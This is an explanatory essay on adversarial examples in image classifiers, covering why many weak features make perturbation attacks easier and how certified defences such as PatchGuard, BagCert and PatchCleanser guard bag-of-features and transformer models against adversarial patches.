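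## Does adding up many weak features make a classifier easier to fool?

BagNet and the older bag-of-visual-words models add up many pieces of weak evidence, so an attacker who shifts every piece slightly in the same direction might change the total a lot. This is also one of the best-known explanations of why tiny perturbations fool neural networks in general.

### How small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, started with a linear classifier that gives each number in an image its own weight. Suppose an attacker may change each of the $n$ numbers by at most $\epsilon$. The most damaging choice is to raise every number with a positive weight by $\epsilon$ and lower every number with a negative weight by $\epsilon$. If the weights have an average size of $\bar w$, the score rises by

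$$\epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \epsilon\, n\, \bar w .$$

The limit on each number stays the same however large the image is, but the effect on the score grows with $n$.

A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 pixel values. Suppose the gap between the "bicycle" and "unicycle" logits were a weighted sum of these values, with each value between 0 and 1 and each weight of size 0.01. Changing every value by one brightness step, 1/255, in the worst direction would shift the gap by 5.9, enough to reverse the gap of 2 in the earlier bicycle example. Random changes of the same size would typically shift it by about 0.015, because their effects mostly cancel out.

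Goodfellow and colleagues perturbed images of handwritten 3s and 7s to fool a linear classifier that told them apart. It misclassified 1.6% of the ordinary images and 99% of the perturbed ones. The perturbation was large, a quarter of the range from black to white, but people can still read such digits easily.

Goodfellow and colleagues attacked neural networks with the fast gradient sign method, a white-box attack that takes a single step, moving every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the error. The method treats the network as if it were linear near the image. With the same limit as for the 3s and 7s, a network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, and pointed out that designers choose nearly linear components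 because these are easier to train.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes the linear explanation of adversarial examples. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined together, and if the explanation were strictly true, an image and its perturbed version should lie on the same piece. The paper found that they usually lie on different pieces, and that the network is less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. This refutes the strict version of the explanation. But the accumulation argument doesn't need the network to be exactly linear, because small changes can still add up across several pieces if most of them keep pushing the score the same way.

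### Does faking more features cost more?

If the accumulation argument is right, more inputs should make an attack easier. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, suggested nearly the opposite in *Models, myths, dreams, and Cheshire cat grins*. He argued that if a network labels a picture of a pig an airliner, but also has to report "has wings" and "has fur", the picture would still have fur and no wings. An attacker could fake those answers too, but Armstrong hoped each additional feature would make this harder.

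A commenter doubted that the network would detect fur and wings correctly, and suggested that it might call the pig an airliner because it detects wings and no fur. The commenter proposed a simple rule that changing a unit's output by $d$ takes $d^2$ effort. Under this rule, the attacker does best by changing many features a little. In a network with many layers, high-level features such as fur would end up almost as wrong as the final answer, while low-level ones such as edges would be harder to fake.

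This rule is enough to work out when Armstrong is right. Take a classifier that adds up $n$ features, each with a weight of 1. Let the margin $m$ be the amount by which the total has to fall before the answer changes. The attacker's changes must add up to $m$, and the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal. Each feature then changes by $m/n$, and the effort is

$$n \left(\frac{m}{n}\right)^2 = \frac{m^2}{n} .$$

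Suppose a classifier adds up its features with equal weight, and an image's total is 10 above the decision threshold. An attacker can remove that margin by lowering one feature by 10 or a hundred features by 0.1 each. The sum of the squared changes is 100 in the first case and only 1 in the second. If the margin stays the same, adding more features therefore makes the classifier easier to fool, because a smaller overall change is enough.

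But adding features can also increase the margin. If each feature contributes $c$, the margin is $cn$ and the effort is $c^2 n$. With $c = 0.5$, the effort is 1 for 4 features and 25 for 100. In this case Armstrong is right about the total effort, although each feature still has to change by only 0.5.

Between these cases, the effort stays constant if the margin grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$. An additional feature with a weight of 1 therefore makes the classifier harder to fool only if it adds more than about half as much to the margin as the average existing feature. Adding many much weaker features with the same weight makes the classifier easier to fool.

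#### Requiring every feature

Armstrong's argument seems to fit better with a classifier that labels an image "airliner" only if all the features of an airliner are present. Suppose an image lacks all $n$ features, and each needs a change of $t$ to count as present. To get the image labelled "airliner", an attacker must change all of them, and the squared changes add up to $nt^2$. But if the features of a real airliner are each only $t$ above the threshold, an attacker can prevent the label by removing one feature, which takes a squared change of only $t^2$.

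The table compares this classifier with one that adds up the same features and outputs "airliner" if the total is above zero. Each of the 100 features has a value of 0.5 if present and −0.5 if missing.

| Attack | Effort if the classifier adds | Effort if it requires all |
|---|---|---|
| Fake an airliner, no features present | 25 | 25 |
| Fake an airliner, 40 features present | 1 | 15 |
| Make a real airliner unrecognisable | 25 | 0.25 |

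If a picture has none of an airliner's features, a classifier that requires all of them is no harder to fool into labelling it an airliner than one that adds features up. It is harder to fool when the picture already has some of the features, because an adding classifier lets these make up for the missing ones. However, making the classifier mislabel a real airliner is a hundred times easier if it requires every feature. Requiring every feature therefore hinders targeted attacks but can make untargeted ones easier.

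An untargeted attack matters less if the classifier can report low confidence when no class fits. The attack then only stops it from recognising the airliner, whereas a classifier that must always name a class makes an error. Goodfellow and colleagues tested something similar, an RBF network, which measures how closely the entire image matches a template. Perturbations caused errors on 55.4% of digits, but the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary images. However, the network generalised poorly, and their attempts to build deeper networks with the same resistance failed because these didn't learn even their training images well.

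#### What the calculation assumes

The calculation assumes that the attacker can change each feature independently and that each takes an equally large change to the image. Real attackers change pixels, and a pixel usually affects many features. A change that weakens "fur" may also strengthen "wings", so the attack can succeed with a smaller change than the formula predicts. The attack needs a larger change if the two features require opposite changes to the same pixels.

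The difficulty of faking many features also depends on how the perturbation is limited. The usual limit applies to each pixel separately, so leaving some pixels unchanged doesn't let the attacker change others more. If each feature depends on different pixels and can be faked within the limit, faking a hundred is no harder than faking one. There is therefore little reason to share Armstrong's hope for this common kind of attack, unless faking the features requires conflicting changes to the same pixels or some features are too robust to fake within the limit.

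### Why accurate classifiers use fragile features

With unequal weights, the smallest change that flips a linear classifier's answer has squared length $m^2 / \sum_i w_i^2$, where $m$ is the score and $w_i$ are the weights. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) similarly states that small adversarial perturbations are possible when the score is much smaller than the length of the weight vector. Giving little weight to features that are easy to shift could protect a classifier, but ordinary training does not encourage this.

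Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that networks are vulnerable because they learn features that predict the class but that a small perturbation can reverse. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the right label, and robust if it still does under attack. A useful but non-robust feature improves accuracy on ordinary images but also helps an attacker.

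They analysed a simple case in which the images of each class form a bell-shaped cloud. If the features vary independently, the most accurate classifier weights each feature by its average value divided by its variance. This favours features that vary little, even if their values are tiny. The following invented example has two classes with opposite average values.

| Feature | Average value | Standard deviation | Weight |
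|---|---|---|---|
| A | ±1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | ±0.1 | 0.05 | 40 |

With feature A alone, the classifier is right on 84% of unattacked images, and changing its answer on a typical image takes an effort of 1. Adding feature B raises the accuracy to nearly 99% but lowers the effort to 0.016, because a small change is enough to reverse feature B. The fragility here comes from the weight that training gives to a small, consistent difference, and it doesn't require many features.

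### Useful features or bugs?

Ilyas and colleagues tested their idea by training a network on images with labels that look wrong. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. They perturbed a picture of a dog, for example, until an ordinary network labelled it "cat", then added it to a new training set with that label. The picture still obviously looked like a dog to a person. They did this for the whole collection, trained a new network on the result, and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

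If perturbations only exploited quirks of the network they were made for, the new network should have learnt nothing about real cats. The table shows its accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards a fixed wrong class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

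The fixed version is the stricter test. If all the dogs are labelled "cat", a network that learns from their visible shape will call real dogs "cat". In the random version, robust features can help the network, because the attack can also nudge them slightly towards the new label. In the fixed version, the network got 43.7% right despite the misleading visible features, while guessing among CIFAR-10's ten classes would give 10%. This is strong evidence that the perturbations contained cues that apply to real photographs.

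#### Nakkiran's counterexample

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that other perturbations contain no such cues. He attacked one network while requiring ten similar networks to keep giving the right answer, so the attack had to rely on weaknesses specific to its target. It still succeeded on 98.6% of images, but the perturbed images fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the usual attack.

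Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with the wrong labels. A network trained on his perturbed images got 2.5% of ordinary photographs right, compared with 23.7% for one trained on images from the usual attack. His network had learnt the visible content with the shifted labels, so it called real dogs "cat".

Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile cues. The images were almost entirely black or almost entirely white, and 10% had the wrong label. A simple classifier can solve this task and withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is 1. A ResNet trained until it had memorised nearly all the wrong labels gave a different answer on almost every test image when the pixels changed by up to 0.01. The network was robust when he stopped training early. Overfitting can therefore make a classifier fragile even without weak features.

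Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that they had never claimed adversarial examples can't be bugs. They had claimed that fixing the bugs won't be enough, because accurate networks also learn useful features that are fragile. They added that Nakkiran's perturbations neither transferred to other networks nor taught a new network anything useful, which fits their view that attacks transfer because different networks learn the same fragile features. In their own experiment, the network designs that learnt most from the wrongly labelled images were also the ones the original attack fooled most often.

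The two sets of results are compatible, and both kinds of weakness clearly exist. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps the distinction and calls attacks that exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights "adversarial bugs". The useful features matter more for black-box attacks built using another network.

#### A feature need not be a patch

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, including how furry the picture is overall or how two distant parts relate to each other. Nakkiran gives the example of an attack that turns a dog into a plane by making the picture bluer, since planes usually appear against the sky. That blue tint can cover the entire image. The experiment with wrong labels therefore doesn't show whether the fragile features are local, or that networks are fragile because they add up local features. A network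 that uses the whole layout could have fragile features too.

Some of these features may be small parts of objects. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that a network's non-robust features can respond to details such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, which predict the class well but are easy to alter. This would connect the dispute to BagNet, but it is one of several possible sources of fragility.

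Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, comes closest to addressing whether weak features add up to a fragile one. He broke down CIFAR-10 pictures of trucks and frogs into patterns that each covered the whole image, and measured how useful and how robust each pattern was. No single pattern was clearly both useful and fragile, since the fine-grained ones were fragile but not very useful. When he added up all the patterns below a certain level of robustness, each with the sign that matched the label, he got a single feature that was both useful and fragile. Weak features can therefore add up to a fragile one even when none of them is local.

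Goh also found a weakness in Ilyas and colleagues' definition of useful, non-robust features. Mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one produces a feature that meets the definition, although its useful part isn't fragile. Engstrom and colleagues accepted this but pointed out that their experiment rules out such mixtures as an explanation of their result. An attack on a mixture would change only the useless part, so a network trained on the attacked images with fixed wrong labels would fail on ordinary photographs.

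### Interference inside the network

Since 2022, researchers have proposed that features add up to a vulnerability in another way, through how the network stores them. A layer with 512 units can represent more than 512 features if it lets them overlap, which is called superposition. This works on ordinary images because only a few features are active at a time. If $v_j$ is the direction that stands for feature $j$ in the layer and $a_j$ is how active the feature is, a later layer that reads the feature obtains

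$$a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \, (v_i \cdot v_j) ,$$

where the sum is interference from the other features. Suppose 100 features each overlap with "wings" by 0.05. An attacker who raises all of them by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the reading for "wings", even though none of them has anything to do with wings.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that small artificial networks became more than three times as vulnerable to attacks as superposition developed, but was cautious about drawing conclusions about real networks. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), Gorton and Lewis trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. Sparser features led to more superposition and more vulnerable networks, apart from a dip where the features formed opposite pairs. Training the networks to resist attacks reduced the superposition.

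In real networks, Gorton and Lewis had no way to change superposition directly and see whether robustness changed, so they could only test whether greater robustness goes with less superposition. They used sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's activity as a sum of a few features and do worse when many features overlap. The autoencoders described robust versions of ResNet-18 more accurately than ordinary ones. Gorton and Lewis conclude that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples and may be the main one, but this correlation is thin evidence that it is the main one.

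In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but not that it is necessary. Their artificial task is especially relevant here because it requires adding up evidence. Each input number is evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. The network has to pass all the evidence through a layer with fewer units than there are classes.

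They proved that the most efficient attack on such a network changes each input in proportion to its effect on the gap between two classes, much as the commenter on Armstrong's post had recommended. Attacks found by the usual step-by-step search closely matched the predicted attack, with a similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 units and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 units, where 1 is a perfect match and random changes score 0. The attacks altered evidence for classes unrelated to either the right answer or the wrong one.

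Stevinson and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the correct class, recalculated from the altered inputs, had not changed. A classifier that added up the evidence exactly would have classified all of these inputs correctly, so the errors came from compressing the evidence rather than adding it. This is a good reason not to blame additive evidence for every adversarial example, although the task was artificial and designed so that addition was the correct method.

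In the same experiments, the share of attacks that transferred from one network to another rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' arrangements of features became more alike. Stevinson and colleagues also found the predicted pattern in vision transformers trained on small photographs. Most of these transformers had a narrow layer added before the classifier to force features to overlap. Vision transformers have access to the whole image, so such access doesn't prevent this weakness.

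The superposition and fragile-feature accounts may describe the same process at different levels. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations in the wrong-label experiment contained interfering combinations of individually useful features. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) found that networks trained to resist attacks drop more features than ordinary networks do, and that the dropped features interfere more than those they keep. Because the network has fewer features to store, it needs to overlap them less.

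### Attacks on real bags of features

Ibarra-Vazquez, Olague and colleagues (2021), in *Brain Programming is Immune to Adversarial Attacks*, compared a refined bag of visual words with four deep networks. The bag-of-words method summarised SIFT descriptors as Fisher vectors, which record more than counts, and fed them to a linear classifier. The task was to tell one type of artwork, such as drawings or sculptures, from unrelated background pictures.

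The researchers used the fast gradient sign method to perturb images against each deep network, then tested all the classifiers on those images. On drawings, the strongest perturbation made for VGG reduced VGG's accuracy from 92% to 19%. The bag's accuracy fell only from 74% to about 57%. The comparison is unfair, however, because the researchers didn't design a perturbation for the bag.

Perturbations made for a different network allow a fairer comparison. On drawings, the bag lost 16 to 17 percentage points, and the deep networks lost 5 to 18. On paintings, the bag lost less than 2 points, while the results for deep networks ranged from a slight gain to a loss of 48. The bag was therefore about as vulnerable as the deep networks on drawings and among the more resistant classifiers on paintings.

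Another attack in the same study targeted every classifier directly. In this black-box attack, a search program changed up to 10,000 pixels and kept the changes that worked best. The table shows how often the attack changed each classifier's answer.

| Artwork | Bag of visual words | Four deep networks |
|---|---|---|
| Iconography | 32% | 32–46% |
| Paintings | 0% | 54–64% |
| Landscape paintings | 40% | 54–66% |
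| Drawings | 38% | 68–78% |
| Sculptures | 60% | 54–62% |
| Black-and-white engravings | 0% | 20–50% |
| Colour engravings | 60% | 22–50% |

Averaged over the seven types of artwork, the attack succeeded on 33% of images for the bag and 49–55% for the deep networks. This doesn't support the idea that a bag of local features is especially easy to fool, but it doesn't establish that bags are safer either. The bag was the easiest to fool on colour engravings, and it was much less accurate to begin with on several types. The search was also weak, with 50 candidates and 30 rounds, so an attack may have existed even when the search didn't find one. And people can see 10,000 changed pixels, unlike the perturbations that Goodfellow and colleagues had in mind.

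BagNet would make a better comparison, because it is similar to ResNet-50 and an attacker can calculate its gradients. The best-known attacks on BagNets use adversarial patches, which *PatchGuard* (2020) defends against. For small perturbations, BagNet's design allows a partial prediction. Because BagNet averages the scores of its image patches, adding more patches with similar evidence doesn't amplify the attack. A perturbation that lowers the lead of "bicycle" by 0.1 in every patch also lowers the overall lead by 0.1, whether there are ten patches or a thousand.

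Averaging predictions doesn't make a classifier harder to fool. Goodfellow and colleagues averaged the predictions of twelve networks trained on handwritten digits. A perturbation designed for the whole group caused errors on 91.1% of images, slightly more than the 89.4% for a single network. In BagNet, small changes to the image would have to add up mostly inside each patch, where a 33-pixel square still contains 3,267 numbers. Neighbouring patches overlap, so a change to one pixel has to work in several patches at once, which restricts the attacker somewhat.

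BagNet's robustness to perturbations therefore depends on how far an attacker can shift a typical patch's score compared with the correct class's average lead. The patch scores come from a deep nonlinear network, which could in principle learn to ignore small changes, unlike a purely linear classifier. Testing whether BagNet's patch scores are more fragile than ResNet-50's features would require running the same white-box attack on both networks, using images that both classify correctly. There seems to be no well-known test of this kind.

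## What can a small patch do to a local network and to a global one?

An adversarial patch, such as a sticker, affects only a few of the image regions that BagNet scores. It can still change the answer, because BagNet averages the scores and any one of them can be arbitrarily large. Several defences use the limit on the number of affected regions to prove that, for some images, no patch of a given size can change the answer.

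### How many scores a sticker can reach

BagNet-17 scores squares that are 17 pixels wide and spaced 8 pixels apart. A 224-pixel picture has 26 × 26 = 676 such positions. *PatchGuard*, which describes a defence built on BagNet, gives a formula for how many of them a sticker can affect. If the sticker is $p$ pixels wide, the receptive field is $r$ pixels wide and neighbouring positions are $s$ pixels apart, the sticker affects at most

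$$\left\lceil \frac{p + r - 1}{s} \right\rceil$$

positions in each direction, where the brackets mean rounding up. A 31-pixel sticker gives (31 + 17 − 1) / 8 = 5.9, which rounds up to 6. It can therefore change at most 6 × 6 = 36 of the 676 scores, or about 5%. The count is the same for a 32-pixel sticker, which covers about 2% of the picture.

ResNet-50 has no such protection. Its receptive field is 483 pixels wide, more than twice the width of the picture, so a patch placed anywhere lies in the receptive field of most positions. In a test on 5,000 ImageNet pictures, patches covering 3% of each picture made ResNet-50 mislabel 99.9% of the pictures. The share of positions that favoured a wrong class rose only from 59.9% to 84.4%. *PatchGuard* explains that each unit responds much more strongly to the centre of its receptive field than to the edges, so a distant patch has little influence.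 But the attack also created extremely large scores for the wrong class, which dominated the average.

A plain BagNet has the same weakness. Suppose "bicycle" leads "lawnmower" by 2 points at every position. The 640 positions out of the sticker's reach give "bicycle" a total lead of 1,280 points. To overturn it, the attacker needs "lawnmower" to lead by an average of about 36 points at the 36 positions within reach. That would be a huge gap, but nothing in BagNet rules it out.

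### Limiting each score

In 2020 Zhang, Yuan and colleagues fixed this with Clipped BagNet, which replaces each score $u$ with $\tanh(0.05u - 1)$, a value between −1 and 1. A score of 20 becomes 0, a score of 60 becomes 0.96, and a score of 6,000 becomes almost exactly 1.

Clipping makes a guarantee possible. At each affected position, the attacker can at most push "bicycle" down to −1 and "lawnmower" up to 1, a difference of 2, so $k$ affected positions give a difference of at most $2k$. Clipped BagNet therefore certifies a picture if the correct class's lead from the unaffected positions is greater than $2k$.

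For the 31-pixel sticker, $2k$ is 72. If "bicycle" has an average lead of 0.15 at the other 640 positions, its total lead is 96 and no sticker of that size can change the answer. With an average lead of 0.1, the total is 64, which is too low for a certificate. The rule then can't exclude a successful attack, though there may not be one.

The usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that the system labels correctly and for which it can prove that no patch of a given size, whatever its content or position, will change the label. On ImageNet, Clipped BagNet has a certified accuracy of only 7.1% against patches covering 2% of the image. Clipping also lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures, from 56.5% for a plain BagNet to 49.5%. *PatchGuard* found that clipping hurts networks with small receptive fields most, because only a few of their positions give evidence for the right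 class, and these can outweigh the rest only if their scores are large.

### Deleting the most suspicious block

Clipped BagNet leaves the attacker's scores in the total, whereas PatchGuard is designed to remove them. For each class, PatchGuard sets negative scores to zero, finds the 6×6 block of positions with the most evidence for that class, deletes the block and adds up the remaining scores. It then predicts the class with the highest total.

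The attacker then faces a dilemma. A sticker that creates a lot of evidence for "lawnmower" makes its own block the one that PatchGuard deletes, while a sticker that creates little evidence has little effect. The proof follows from this. Let $t$ be the evidence for "lawnmower" outside the sticker's block and $e$ the evidence that the attacker creates inside it. PatchGuard deletes the block with the most evidence, so the amount it deletes, $e'$, is at least $e$. The total that remains is

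$$t + e - e' \leq t .$$

The attacker therefore can't raise "lawnmower" above $t$, the amount it already had elsewhere in the picture.

The sticker can still wipe out the evidence for "bicycle" in its own block, and PatchGuard will then delete the strongest remaining block. Suppose the picture has 100 points of evidence for "bicycle", with 15 in the sticker's block and 12 in the strongest remaining block. Then at least 73 points survive. If "lawnmower" has 60 points outside the sticker's block, no sticker at that location can make "lawnmower" win. PatchGuard certifies the picture if the correct class passes this check at every sticker location and against every wrong class.

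Deleting a block from a clean image barely lowers accuracy, because BagNet uses evidence from many parts of the image. On ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, deleting a 6×6 block reduced BagNet-17's average accuracy from 95.9% to 95.8%. The table shows how the size of the receptive field affects PatchGuard's results on ImageNette with a 2% patch. The same formula gives the counts for BagNet-9 and BagNet-33.

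| Network | Positions affected | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 25 of 729 (3%) | 91.8% | 82.8% |
| BagNet-17 | 36 of 676 (5%) | 95.0% | 86.7% |
| BagNet-33 | 64 of 576 (11%) | 96.3% | 86.0% |

Smaller receptive fields aren't always safer. A patch affects the fewest positions in BagNet-9, but the network starts with weaker evidence and has the lowest certified accuracy.

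On the full ImageNet task, PatchGuard with BagNet-17 reached a certified accuracy of 26.0% against patches covering 2% of the image. Much of its advantage over Clipped BagNet comes from its training, which hides the strongest block of evidence for the correct class so that the network learns to classify images without it. With ordinary training, PatchGuard's certified accuracy was only 13.3%.

### Training for the certificate

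Metzen and Yatsura (2021), in *Efficient Certified Defenses against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*, trained a network directly for certification. Their system, BagCert, uses a network similar to BagNet but restricts the score at each position to 0 or 1 for each class. Brendel and Bethge had already found that BagNet keeps most of its accuracy when a threshold turns its scores into 0s and 1s.

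BagCert certifies a picture if the lead from the unaffected positions exceeds $k$. This is the same rule as Clipped BagNet's $2k$ on a different scale, because BagCert's scores span 1 point instead of 2.

The real improvement is over de-randomised smoothing, a method that Levine and Feizi published in 2020. It shows a network many small pieces of the picture separately and takes a majority vote. Its rule requires the winner's lead over all the votes, including those within the sticker's reach, to exceed $2k$. *PatchGuard* gives an example of what this misses. Suppose a row of eleven votes reads

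C C W C C W C C W C C

where C is correct and W is wrong, and an attacker can change three neighbouring votes. The overall lead is 8 − 3 = 5, which is less than 6, so de-randomised smoothing can't certify the picture. But any three neighbours include one vote that is already wrong. The attacker can therefore turn only two correct votes, and the correct class still wins by 6 to 5. BagCert's rule captures this, since the unaffected votes always give a lead of 4 and only 3 votes are at risk. Metzen and Yatsura found that this rule typically adds about 3 points to the certified accuracy of the same network.

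Training a network with zeros and ones is difficult because a small change to its weights usually doesn't change the output, so the output doesn't show which way to adjust them. Metzen and Yatsura kept the zeros and ones when computing the answer but used a smooth curve to calculate the adjustments. On CIFAR-10's small pictures, BagCert reached 86% accuracy without attack and 60% certified accuracy against 5×5-pixel patches, and it certified 10,000 pictures in 43 seconds.

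### Covering the patch in the picture

All these defences rely on small receptive fields or small pieces of the image. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) removes that requirement by masking parts of the image itself, so it works with any classifier.

PatchCleanser uses a set of 36 square masks, arranged so that at least one will completely cover the sticker. For a 32-pixel sticker and a 224-pixel picture, the masks are 64 pixels wide and usually 33 pixels apart. The program then works as follows:

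1. It applies each mask in turn and classifies the 36 masked copies. If all the labels agree, it outputs that label.
2. If they disagree, it takes each copy whose label differs from the majority and applies every mask again on top of the first. If all these doubly masked copies have the same label, it outputs that label.
3. If no minority label passes this test, it outputs the majority label.

Suppose a sticker makes the network label a bicycle "lawnmower". The copy whose mask hides the sticker gets the label "bicycle". Adding a second mask to that copy doesn't change the label, so "bicycle" passes the second test. Another copy, with the sticker still visible, might get the minority label "unicycle". One of the second masks added to that copy will cover the sticker and restore the label "bicycle", so "unicycle" fails.

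The guarantee requires the network to label the clean picture correctly under every pair of masks. The program then can't output a wrong label at any step. In step 1, the copy without the sticker gets the correct label, so the labels can't all agree on a wrong one. In step 2, a wrong minority label always fails because one of the additional masks hides the sticker. If the majority label is wrong, the copy without the sticker is in the minority and passes the test, so the program never reaches step 3.

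This certificate requires the network to have enough evidence left when two squares, together up to 16% of the picture, are missing, but that evidence need not be additive. A network that uses the whole picture can still qualify, but not if it needs every part. The relational bicycle classifier, for example, would fail if a mask hid the frame.

### Certified accuracy at the same patch size

Xiang and colleagues compared the defences on ImageNet against a square patch covering 2% of the picture. The figures for BagCert came from its designers.

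| Defence | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped BagNet | 49.5% | 7.1% |
| De-randomised smoothing (ResNet) | 44.4% | 14.0% |
| BagCert | 45.3% | 22.7% |
| PatchGuard (BagNet-17) | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| PatchCleanser (ResNet) | 81.6% | 53.0% |
| PatchCleanser (vision transformer) | 83.9% | 62.1% |

PatchCleanser with a vision transformer can guarantee the right label on more pictures than a plain BagNet labels correctly without any attack. Better classification accounts for only part of the gain, because PatchCleanser with the transformer also certifies a larger share of the pictures it labels correctly, about three-quarters compared with just under half for PatchGuard. Small receptive fields made the early guarantees possible, but they now seem to be a disadvantage.

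The defences built on local networks are faster. BagCert takes about 14 milliseconds per picture and PatchGuard with BagNet takes 44, compared with 672 for PatchCleanser with the transformer. With fewer masks, PatchCleanser takes 79 milliseconds and still has a certified accuracy of 44.3%.

More recent comparisons also favour masking. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) reports that masking defences outperform voting defences when only the top label counts. In *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026), PatchCURE, a more efficient successor to PatchCleanser, reached 81.4% accuracy without an attack and 53.4% certified accuracy against 32-pixel patches. The best voting defence tested was about 10 percentage points less accurate without an attack and had 41.4% certified accuracy.

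The highest recent figure is a certified accuracy of 75.5% against 2% patches, which Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) claim in *CertMask*. CertMask uses only one round of masks, arranged so that a fixed number of them, six in the main experiments, cover any possible patch. If the network's labels for the masked images disagree and one label occurs exactly six times, CertMask outputs that label. Otherwise it outputs the majority label.

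Lyu and colleagues prove that the masks cover every patch position, but not that the vote then picks the right label. The voting rule seems open to attack. If the sticker is hidden in six of 54 masked copies, and those six are correctly labelled "bicycle", an attacker could design the sticker so that one other copy also gets "bicycle" and the remaining 47 get "lawnmower". "Bicycle" then occurs seven times instead of six, and CertMask outputs "lawnmower". Unless a proof rules out such attacks, PatchCleanser's 62.1% is the safer figure to rely on.

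### What the guarantees leave out

Every certificate assumes a maximum patch size. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy with the vision transformer falls from 62.1% for a 32-pixel patch to 46.1% for a 64-pixel patch and 20.5% for a 112-pixel patch, which covers a quarter of the picture. No defence can work against patches of every size, because a large enough patch can hide the whole object.

The shape and number of patches also matter. In a test on 500 pictures, Xiang and colleagues certified 68.2% against a square patch covering 1% of the image, but only 49.8% against any rectangle of up to that area. They certified 63.2% against a single 2% patch and 45.8% against two separate 1% patches. The total area was the same, but PatchCleanser had to mask two places at once, and certifying a picture required correct labels under four masks.

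PatchGuard works less well against several patches because it searches for one suspicious block. *DetectorGuard* (2021), which uses BagNet to protect programs that locate objects in pictures, notes this weakness and limits the scores instead. Clipped BagNet's rule depends only on the number of affected positions, so they needn't be adjacent. But two 32-pixel patches can together affect 72 positions, which raises the required lead from 72 to 144. Zhou and colleagues report that PatchCURE with BagNet couldn't certify any pictures against two patches of any size. With the transformer, it failed when the patches were at least 48 pixels wide.

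None of these methods covers a perturbation spread over the whole image. Such a perturbation affects all 676 of BagNet-17's positions, so there are no unaffected positions in which to count a class's lead, and a small mask can't remove the perturbation. A network with a good patch certificate could therefore still be easy to fool with changes too small to see.

Certified accuracy is measured on clean test pictures with known labels, but once a system is in use, the user doesn't know whether a new picture already has a sticker on it. Zhou and colleagues proved that earlier masking methods can't certify a picture if a sticker on it has changed the network's answer. These methods certify a picture only if its masked copies get the same label as the unmasked picture, and hiding the sticker changes the label. PatchCleanser may still recover the right answer, but the user gets no confirmation that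 it is right.

MRCert uses up to four masks to solve this. On pictures that an attacker had successfully altered, it gave the right label with a certificate 35.1% of the time for 16-pixel patches and 24.8% for 32-pixel patches. PatchCURE scored zero in both cases. The extra guarantee comes with lower ordinary certified accuracy. Against 32-pixel patches, MRCert's is 39.5%, about 14 points below PatchCURE's.

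Some systems guarantee only that they will detect a patch, not that they will recover the right label. Xiang and colleagues tested one called Minority Reports, which reached a certified accuracy of up to 74.3% by this standard. On the pictures certified this way, an attacker can't cause a wrong answer without setting off the alarm, but can set it off every time. That may be acceptable when a person can take over, though not in a driverless car.

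### How a patch spreads through a vision transformer

The long-range attention that lets some transformers recognise how parts are arranged also lets a sticker affect the whole picture. The softmax function turns each patch's relevance scores into weights that add up to 1, just as it turns logits into probabilities, and one patch can take nearly all of the weight. Suppose a sticker fills one of a picture's 196 patches and gets a relevance score of 10, while the other 195 get 0. The sticker then receives about 99% of the weight. If the attacker achieves this for every patch in the image, information from the sticker replaces most of the information each patch would otherwise have received. BagNet's counting argument no longer helps, because the sticker affects every position.

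Early comparisons disagreed about whether patches fool transformers more easily than convolutional networks. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021) found transformers more resistant to adversarial patches. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (Gu, Tresp and Qin, 2022) found them more vulnerable, although they coped better with patches damaged by natural distortions such as noise. The transformers' attention mechanism helped them ignore the natural damage, but adversarial patches redirected it to themselves.

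Differences between the attacks probably explain much of the disagreement. Naseer and colleagues used a universal patch, a single pattern designed for many pictures, while Gu and colleagues optimised the patch for each picture. In *Patch-Fool*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) designed an attack specifically against attention and also found transformers more vulnerable than convolutional networks, but the ranking depended on how many pixels within a patch the attacker changed and how strongly. A general claim that one type of network is safer against patches therefore means little unless it specifies the attack.

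*Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) targeted the relevance scores by training the patch to draw attention from every part of the image. Patches covering just 0.5% of the image reduced the accuracy of vision transformers on ImageNet to as low as 0%. This is good evidence that a patch can attack a transformer through its attention, and that attacks not designed to do this can make a transformer look safer than it is.

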